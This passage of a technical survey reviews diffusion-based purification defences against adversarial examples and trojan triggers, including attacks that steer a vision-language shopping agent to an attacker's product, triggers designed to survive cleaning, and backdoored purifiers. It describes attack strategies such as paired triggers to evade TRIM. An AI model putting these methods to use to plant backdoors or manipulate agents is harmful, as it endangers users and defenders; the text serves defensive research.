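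Liu and Wei regard the 23.7 per cent as genuine robustness and the rest as gradient masking. They argue that an attack averaged over many random draws targets the average system, while the system uses a single draw at test time. Perturbations computed for two different sets of random numbers pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction. Averaging with EOT raised the similarity to the best direction to only 0.17.

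Calling the rest masking slightly overstates the case, because a defender who draws fresh noise for each input does prevent the attacker from knowing the noise in advance. The 23.7 per cent describes a stronger attacker than the one in the table above. However, an attacker who can submit the same image many times gets a new draw on every attempt and may need the classifier to fail only once. The 59.3 per cent may also be too high, because Du and colleagues reduced a different discrete-step purifier to 41.6 per cent with a single draw, without knowing the noise in advance.

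### Where purified images end up

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it moves them closer. The average L2 distance rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards, and the largest change to any value rose from 0.031 to 0.316. Structural similarity, a measure intended to reflect how alike two pictures look, fell from 0.97 to 0.80. Purification also increased the distance on ImageNet and when they replaced the attack with random noise.

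Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own random numbers, which affect the output about 170 times as much as the attacker's changes. But when Liu and Wei held the random numbers fixed, the purifier drew similar inputs together, shrinking a cloud of slightly altered copies of one image from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. Purification thus moves the image to a new position and reduces the effect of the attacker's changes. The defence works if the new position is well inside the correct class.

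They measured this effect with a compression rate. For a purifier *f* with fixed random numbers and a small random change η, it is

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

A rate of 0.25 means two images end up a quarter as far apart as they started. The accuracies below are for an attacker who knows the random numbers.

| Noise step, out of 1,000 | Compression rate | Accuracy under attack |
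|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.42 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

The pattern held across several kinds of sampler. A version that ran only the denoising half, without the initial noise, compressed slightly more and kept 34.9 per cent accuracy at step 100. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the defence works mainly by masking the perturbation with noise. Liu and Wei attribute the compression to the denoiser's pull towards typical images. This pull mostly removes changes that lead off the manifold and preserves those along it, so purification has the same weakness as MagNet's ideal projector.

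Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, also found that purifiers seldom undo a perturbation and more often redirect it. They randomly raised or lowered every value of an image by 16/255 and recorded how the purified image changed. Relatively few places stayed the same, and many more shifted in one consistent direction, whichever way the input had moved.

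Wang and colleagues use this behaviour to explain why BPDA works poorly against diffusion purifiers. JPEG compression and blurring are close to the identity function that BPDA substitutes for them, but diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images. In tests by Du and colleagues, DiffPure kept 80 per cent accuracy under BPDA, nearly twice its accuracy under attacks using exact gradients.

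This is probably only part of the explanation. BPDA needs the purifier's derivative to resemble the identity's, and a purifier that shifted every image by the same amount would meet that condition even if the shift were large. When Liu and Wei fixed the random numbers, BPDA cut a diffusion purifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 64 to 30 per cent, which suggests that much of the difficulty of attacking the purifier comes from its randomness.

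### Keeping the purifier secret

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attack fails when the attacker doesn't know which purifier is in use. For 500 ImageNet-style images, they computed perturbations with a budget of 4/255 through a small stand-in purifier with three denoising steps, then tried them against eight other purifiers. The attacker knew the classifier, which was the same in every test.

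| Purifier in use | Attack on the bare classifier | BPDA with EOT | Gradient through the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31% | 78% | 94% |
| JPEG | 19% | 54% | 82% |
| DiffPure | 6% | 16% | 64% |
| Sample-specific noise | 6% | 64% | 91% |

The figures are the shares of images that the classifier got wrong. DiffPure causes errors on about 5 per cent of clean images, so the attack on the bare classifier added almost no errors. The stand-in attack caused errors on 58 to 91 per cent of images across the five diffusion purifiers and took 2.3 minutes per image.

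The attacker's stand-in for DiffPure has to be similar to it. Perturbations computed through a mean filter fooled DiffPure only 7 per cent of the time. Still, as with MagNet, an attacker can get most of what they need by building a similar defence.

### Realistic reconstructions and stronger noise

Learned image compressors, which are autoencoders trained to store an image in few bits, can also serve as purifiers. Some are trained only to keep the rebuilt image close to the original. Others are also trained to make it look like a real photograph, so they add plausible but invented detail, such as the texture of leaves.

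*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) attacked both kinds of compressor on ImageNet, computing gradients through the compressor or through a second network trained to imitate it. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier under the strongest attack found for each compressor.

| Compressor | 4/255, less realistic | 4/255, more realistic | 8/255, less realistic | 8/255, more realistic |
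|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| JPEG | 5.2% | – | 0.2% | – |

The more realistic version did better in every comparison. The compressors are deterministic, so noisy gradients can't explain the difference, and Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking doesn't either. They suggest that realistic output keeps the image within the range the classifier was trained on, and that the invented detail obscures the perturbation.

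The accuracies are probably too high, since the attacks normally ran for only 10 steps and MRIC was tested against only the basic attack. Liu and Wei's results also cast doubt on realism as a general explanation. Liu and Wei measured how closely sets of purified images resembled sets of clean ones, and found no consistent relationship between this resemblance and robustness across diffusion purifiers and noise levels. Realistic compressors may do better for some other reason, such as shrinking the perturbation more.

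To avoid the noise-level dilemma, Lee and Kim proposed purifying the image several times, with more noise in later rounds. With eight rounds, their defence kept 55.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT. Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had beaten DiffPure, and did not design an attack for the new defence.

NADD, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, adds much more noise than DiffPure and then steers the denoiser back towards the received image. At noise levels of up to 16, many times the whole range from black to white, almost nothing of the picture remains, so the steering has to restore its content. The received image *x* may contain a perturbation, so NADD aims for a random point in a ring around it:

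$$\bar{x}=x+r\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},\quad r\sim\mathcal{U}[\kappa_{\min},\kappa_{\max}],\quad v\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

Each denoising step is a weighted mixture of the model's own step and a step towards $\bar{x}$. The step towards $\bar{x}$ gets less weight as the noise decreases and is dropped before denoising ends.

| Defence, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
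| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% |
| Lee and Kim, eight rounds | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |

The ring itself probably does little to remove the perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest an outer radius of about 0.5 to 0.6, which, spread over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about two brightness levels. The target is therefore still mostly the attacked image. When they let the steering continue to the end, accuracy under attack fell almost to zero, because the denoiser rebuilt the perturbation. The last, unsteered part of the process seems to remove much of the perturbation.

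On ImageNet, NADD kept 44.2 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 42.2 for Lee and Kim's method and 39.1 for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. The ImageNet result may be too high, because AutoAttack is the weaker test for random purifiers, as the CIFAR-10 figures show. NADD has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 47 for eight rounds of Lee and Kim's method. Nguyen and colleagues leave testing against attacks designed for NADD to future work.

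### Purifying the screens that AI agents read

Nearly all of this work uses single photographs at a fixed size. An AI agent that shops or browses for a user processes a whole screen, and its decision may depend on one small picture or a few words. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers on such inputs with an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text.

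The agent had to find a named product on a web-shop page of 960 by 540 pixels with five product photos. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product so that the agent would choose it. Each pixel value could change by up to 64/255, which is easy to see but left the products recognisable to people. The attacker also optimised some of the perturbations to survive JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur. Without a defence, the agent chose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages.

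Most diffusion purifiers first shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels. On questions about text in photographs, a purifier that shrank the image made small text hard to read and lowered accuracy by 36 points. Purifying the image at its original size, in overlapping tiles, lowered accuracy by only 4 points, although this version also combined more random draws. Lin and colleagues therefore used tiles for their main tests.

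They varied the noise level on the shopping pages, against an attacker who knew the agent's model but not the purifier:

| Noise level, as a share of the full process | Loss of clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 52% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 82% |

Accuracy under attack rises steeply as the noise level increases to 0.2, then falls at 0.4, where the noise damages the products themselves.

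Purifiers that adapt the noise to the input did no better than those that use a fixed level. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the regions that the model attends to most, but removing this feature made no clear difference. The sample-specific method, which estimates a noise level for each image, kept 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for a fixed level with the same clean accuracy. Smooth perturbations hardly changed its estimate, so it added too little noise.

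Lin and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The adaptive attack ran for 60 steps on each page. It used exact gradients with checkpointing for the diffusion purifiers and averaged over two noise draws per step.

| Defence | Pages | Attacker unaware | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40% | 8% |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 60 | 40% | 12% |
| Sample-specific noise | 20 | 45% | 30% |
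| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 60 | 85% | 51% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four denoising steps | 60 | 88% | 58% |
| Same, with stronger background noise | 60 | 89% | 81% |

The test used only 60 pages, so the 95 per cent interval is 45 to 70 for the 58 per cent figure and 71 to 90 for the 81 per cent figure. The diffusion purifiers clearly kept more accuracy than JPEG or plain noise, but Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive-attack figures as upper limits. When they extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 15 points for the fixed noise level and 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer.

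Another of their checks suggests that the attack was too weak. On ten pages, raising the budget from 8/255 to 24/255 did not make the attack on Divide-and-Conquer more successful. Even at 128/255, half the range from black to white, the agent still chose correctly 30 per cent of the time. Gaining so little from a larger budget is one of the warning signs from 2018, so a better attack would probably also lower the 58 and 81 per cent figures.

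## Diffusion purification against trojan triggers

The noise that hides an adversarial perturbation is often too weak to hide a trigger. At step 20 of 1,000 on the standard schedule, a diffusion model adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.038 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. A perturbation of 8/255, or 0.031, is smaller and can pass for noise. A white patch on a black background changes each pixel value by 1, about 26 standard deviations. Noise would almost never produce such a patch, so the most plausible clean image contains one, and a good denoiser will redraw it.

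More noise would remove the patch but also the picture, the same problem that DiffPure has with adversarial examples. Defenders have therefore looked for ways to damage the trigger more than the rest of the image.

### Degrading the image and restoring it

Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, proposed ZIP, which blurs the image and lets a diffusion model fill in the lost detail. The blur *A* averages each small block of pixels, and $A^\dagger$ enlarges the result to the original size. Any image *x* then splits into a coarse part, $A^\dagger Ax$, and the detail that blurring removes. ZIP starts from pure noise. At each denoising step, it takes the model's estimate of the clean image, $\hat{x}_0$, and replaces the coarse part with that of the received image $x^*$:

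$$\hat{x}_0\;\leftarrow\;A^\dagger A\,x^*+(I-A^\dagger A)\,\hat{x}_0$$

The received image supplies the layout, and the diffusion model supplies the detail. For CIFAR-10, ZIP repeats the process with a greyscale version and averages the two results.

This rule alone would preserve the trigger's coarse part. A white 3×3 patch always covers one 2×2 block completely, so averaging over 2×2 blocks leaves that block white. Shi and colleagues therefore relax the rule as the noise decreases, which lets the diffusion model change the coarse part too.

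Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, vary the amount of noise across the image instead. They applied ten attacks to CIFAR-10 images and measured how visible each trigger was and how much random noise it took to stop it. The triggers that withstood the most noise were also the most visible, which suggested a defence in three steps:

1. Add 20 steps of noise to the whole image and remove it with a diffusion model.
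2. Compare the result with the received image, pixel by pixel.
3. Add up to 120 steps of noise, with more where the two images differ more, and denoise again.

Both methods need a pretrained diffusion model, but neither needs access to the classifier, its training data or any clean images. The table shows their developers' results on CIFAR-10. The SIG attack overlays faint stripes on the whole picture.

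| Defence and attack | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy on cleaned trigger inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP, BadNets | 100%, 5.5% | 82.3%, 79.0% | 79.1% |
| ZIP, blended | 100%, 7.8% | 80.3%, 72.6% | 58.0% |
| ZIP, BadNets prepared for ShrinkPad | 98.7%, 4.3% | 85.3%, 80.1% | 80.3% |
| SampDetox, BadNets | 100%, 2.1% | 92.0%, 89.6% | 90.2% |
| SampDetox, blended | 99.5%, 2.0% | 93.9%, 90.2% | 86.7% |
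| SampDetox, WaNet | 91.1%, 5.6% | 91.4%, 89.3% | 88.9% |
| SampDetox, SIG | 98.5%, 11.0% | 84.9%, 83.7% | 65.1% |

ZIP's performance depends on how strongly it blurs the image. On ImageNette, averaging over 2×2 blocks left the blended attack with a 26 per cent success rate, and averaging over 4×4 blocks reduced this to 8 per cent. With 8×8 blocks, clean accuracy fell by more than 10 points. The main ImageNette results use 2×2 blocks for BadNets and 4×4 blocks for the other two attacks, although a real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. This choice barely inflates ZIP's results, because 4×4 blocks also work against BadNets and lower clean accuracy by only about one point more than 2×2 blocks do.

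SampDetox needs its heavy noise for some triggers but not others. After the first, light-noise step alone, SIG still succeeded 92 per cent of the time and TrojanNN 47 per cent, but BadNets only 7 per cent. Light noise can therefore defeat a small patch, contrary to what the argument from standard deviations suggests.

### Conflicting results for simple patches

Other researchers have repeated these tests and got very different results. *Lite-BD* (2026) reports that neither method had much effect on BadNets, the oldest attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested ZIP with two trigger sizes in *Beyond Small Patches*, and Yu and colleagues tested both methods with a 2×2 patch of random pixels. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after cleaning.

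| Test | ZIP, BadNets | ZIP, label-consistent | SampDetox, BadNets | SampDetox, label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 5.5% | – | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 7.2% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2×2 | 0.9% | – | 1.0% | – |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 3×3 | 5.6% | 88.2% | – | – |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 7×7 | 39.1% | 81.6% | – | – |
| *Lite-BD* | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 93.8% |

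A faulty installation is unlikely to explain the last row, because in the same tests both methods cut the success rates of the blended attack and WaNet to between 5 and 7 per cent. Patch size probably explains some of the differences. With ZIP in place, BadNets' success rate rose from 6 to 39 per cent when the trigger grew from 3×3 to 7×7, and that of an attack with a simulated physical patch rose from 24 to 71 per cent.

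SampDetox can also miss a trigger that its denoiser redraws faithfully, because its second step looks for places that the denoiser changed and applies heavy noise there. Yang and colleagues prove that trigger regions change more than clean ones, but they assume that the diffusion model has learned nothing about the trigger from its training data. That assumption may not hold for a plain square of colour, which is common in photographs.

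Patch triggers have also caused problems for ZIP outside classification. When *BadToken* (2025) used ZIP to clean images for LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, patch triggers in particular often kept the features that activated the backdoor. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating the whole image uniformly, and instead removes different kinds of trigger in successive stages. According to Yu and colleagues, BDFirewall needs some clean images to set its thresholds.

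### Repainting only the suspicious regions

TRIM, the method that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy propose, changes only the parts of the image that seem to control the prediction. Februus looked for such parts with gradients from inside the model, but TRIM needs only the predicted labels:

1. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the image into regions.
2. TRIM discards any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
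3. It paints over each remaining region in turn and submits the result to the classifier.
4. If the label changes, it marks the region as suspicious.
5. It repaints all the marked regions together and classifies the final image.

TRIM uses Stable Diffusion to repaint regions of larger images. For CIFAR-10, it uses a simple algorithm that spreads colours in from the edge of the hole, so its CIFAR-10 results don't test diffusion models. TRIM also stores the regions it has checked. After 1,000 images from ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it had to repaint only 28 per cent of the candidate regions.

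On CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the average success rate of five attacks from 98 to 4 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 92 to 86 per cent. On ImageNet-10, the published average fell from 78 to 5 per cent, but it includes an attack that succeeded only 10 per cent of the time with no defence. Without that attack, the average fell from 95 to 5 per cent. The Input-Aware attack was the hardest to stop and still succeeded 16 per cent of the time.

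These experiments include a blended attack, which TRIM reduced to about 6 per cent on both datasets. However, the triggers in that comparison were 3×3 pixels, so the result doesn't show that TRIM can remove a faint pattern spread over the whole picture.

Painting over part of a clean image can also change its label, for example if the region is a dog's face. TRIM relies on its filters to prevent this, and their settings strongly affect the results. In a test on ImageNet-10, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the share of candidate regions that TRIM could repaint from 0.15 to 0.5. Clean accuracy fell from 79 to 38 per cent, and the attack's success rate rose from 4 to 12 per cent.

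They did not test TRIM against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could exploit the checking step, which examines regions one at a time. If an image carries two triggers and either alone is enough to produce the attacker's label, painting over one leaves the label unchanged, so TRIM marks neither. In their test with two triggers, the attack succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee TRIM will work against triggers that interact.

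### Restoring the image by its meaning

SemPurify, by Yu and colleagues, cleans the whole image but gives the diffusion model more information about what the picture should contain. An image-tagging model first produces tags, such as "church", "clock" and "cloudy", and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that describes the picture in more detail. SemPurify then blurs the image, and a version of Stable Diffusion redraws it from the blurred copy, the tags and the embedding. The defender does not need access to the classifier, its training data or clean images from the task.

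Yu and colleagues compared SemPurify with other purifiers on five attacks: BadNets, a version of BadNets prepared for ShrinkPad, two blended attacks and WaNet. BDMAE repaints only the regions it flags as suspicious, and DataElixir cleans only the images it flags. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
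| None | 99.9%, 89.4% | 99.8%, 98.1% | 89.9%, 86.2% |
| BDMAE | 40.3%, 88.3% | 26.2%, 97.3% | 35.7%, 80.7% |
| DataElixir | 1.3%, 88.6% | 13.6%, 94.8% | 34.4%, 86.3% |
| SampDetox | 0.9%, 78.1% | 5.3%, 51.9% | 29.4%, 85.7% |
| ZIP | 2.7%, 75.7% | 6.8%, 81.3% | 6.6%, 81.3% |
| SemPurify | 1.2%, 86.3% | 2.4%, 90.8% | 3.2%, 83.7% |

The selective methods usually preserve clean images better than methods that redraw the whole image, but they leave any trigger they overlook intact. BDMAE reduced the success rate of BadNets to below 2 per cent on all three datasets but left that of a blended cartoon trigger at 97 per cent on CIFAR-10. DataElixir left a blended noise trigger at 97 per cent on ImageNette. Methods that redraw the whole image have fewer such failures.

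SemPurify seems to reduce that drawback, though Yu and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves. It also had the highest accuracy on cleaned trigger inputs, at 83 to 86 per cent. It took half a second per ImageNette image, compared with 12 seconds for SampDetox.

The guidance can bring back some of the trigger along with the image. Yu and colleagues tested the two kinds of guidance separately and together on ImageNette, using a cartoon elephant blended faintly into each image as the trigger. With the tags alone, clean accuracy was 57 per cent and the attack succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. With the embedding alone, these figures rose to 73 and 7 per cent, and with both kinds of guidance they were 79 and 6 per cent. The embedding comes from the received image, so it carries more of both the image and the trigger than a few words do.

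The method also worked on two other kinds of model. It cut the success rate of an attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from 98 to 0.2 per cent on one dataset and from 99 to 3 per cent on another. It also suppressed a trigger in a network that enlarges images. The experiments don't include an attacker who knows about SemPurify. Such an attacker might choose a trigger that the tagging model would recognise, so that the tags would lead the diffusion model to reproduce it.

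### Object detectors

An object detector has to find every object, label it and draw a box around it. A trigger can make it mislabel objects, overlook them or report objects that aren't there. Cleaning images is harder for detectors because they need sharp edges to place the boxes. In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied ZIP to an object detector containing a trojan, using COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. ZIP reduced the attack's success from 95 to 3 per cent, but the detector's mean average precision, a score that rewards correct labels and well-placed boxes, fell from 53 to 31 per cent.

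ODPure makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths. A diffusion-based restorer repairs each copy, and the detector runs on all of them. ODPure then groups boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position. It discards boxes that too few copies agree on and keeps the most confident box in each remaining group. This vote relies on Liu and colleagues' finding that corruptions affect triggers unevenly in classifiers.

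ODPure requires access only to the detector's output and needs no training data. In the test where ZIP had badly damaged detection, ODPure reduced the attack's success to 1.5 per cent and kept the precision at 52 per cent. It takes about 15 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car, though Zeng and colleagues expect faster diffusion models to reduce this time.

All three stages of ODPure matter. On COCO, an attack that made objects disappear succeeded 25 per cent of the time against the full method, 38 per cent when ODPure used one randomly chosen repaired copy instead of a vote, and 94 per cent when it skipped the repair.

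### Triggers chosen to survive cleaning

Most of the results so far are for triggers that the attacker chose without planning for a diffusion defence. The BadNets version designed to withstand ShrinkPad is only a partial exception, because its model was trained on images that had been moved and resized, not noised and denoised.

Zeng and colleagues chose two triggers specifically to resist ODPure. A plain white patch has no fine texture for noise or blur to destroy, so the restorer may preserve what remains as part of the scene. A picture of a Poké Ball, the red and white ball from the Pokémon games, looks like a real object, so the restorer might redraw it. The table gives the range of attack success rates after cleaning for two detectors on two datasets.

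| Attack | Chessboard patch | Poké Ball | White patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled objects | 1.5–17.4% | 19.8–46.0% | 52.9–72.6% |
| Overlooked objects | 18.9–28.0% | 17.8–35.1% | 24.4–56.4% |
| Invented objects | 0% | 6.7–29.2% | 37.0–57.0% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because all three triggers were the same size there, whereas the chessboard was larger for the other two attacks. Zeng and colleagues write that ODPure cuts the white patch's success by more than 60 per cent, but the largest cut in their results is about 56 per cent. The detector remained useful. On COCO, precision recovered from 5 to 45 per cent for one of the detectors that the white patch had caused to mislabel objects.

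The trigger in this test was a white square, which is about the simplest possible, and the attacker did not train the detector on cleaned images. An attacker who did so would probably do better, as Pang and colleagues' adapted attack did against manifold projection. Shi and colleagues consider the same strategy against ZIP, where the attacker runs trigger images through the defence and poisons the training data with the results. Yang and colleagues also tested SampDetox against adaptive attacks.

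### When the purifier has a trojan

All these defences rely on large pretrained models, which most users would download. Someone who distrusts a downloaded classifier has the same reason to distrust a downloaded purifier. Yu and colleagues explicitly assume that their tagging model is trustworthy.

Diffusion models can also contain trojans. In the usual attack, a trigger in the starting noise makes the model generate an image chosen by the attacker. In a purifier, the trigger could instead be in the input image. The purifier would clean ordinary images well but turn an image containing the trigger into one of the attacker's chosen class. A classifier without a trojan would then label the purified image correctly, so inspecting the classifier would not reveal the attack.

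*Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) demonstrated this kind of attack. The trojan model steers inputs that contain the trigger towards images the attacker chose, and behaves normally otherwise. The attack lowered both accuracy after purification and certified accuracy, so denoised smoothing is also vulnerable, and its certificates, though still valid, may certify the attacker's chosen prediction.

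*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that one trojaned diffusion model can compromise an entire system, and explains why these trojans are hard to find. Scanners for classifiers can try each class in turn as the attacker's target, but a diffusion model's target could be any image. Gradient-based methods also struggle with the thousands of denoising steps.

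*Elijah* (2023) claims to be the first method to detect and remove trojans in diffusion models. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) tries to reconstruct the trigger without using any images, and prunes parts of the network if it finds one. Pruning needs clean images, but images generated by the suspect model work almost as well. *Diff-Cleanse* also requires access to the model's weights, which a user who has downloaded the purifier already has. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) proposes another way to detect and remove these trojans.

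*Diff-Cleanse* was built for models that generate images from pure noise, in which a trojan produces a target image. A trojan aimed at a purifier could instead change each input image slightly, enough to alter its predicted class, and a scanner that looks for a fixed target might miss it.
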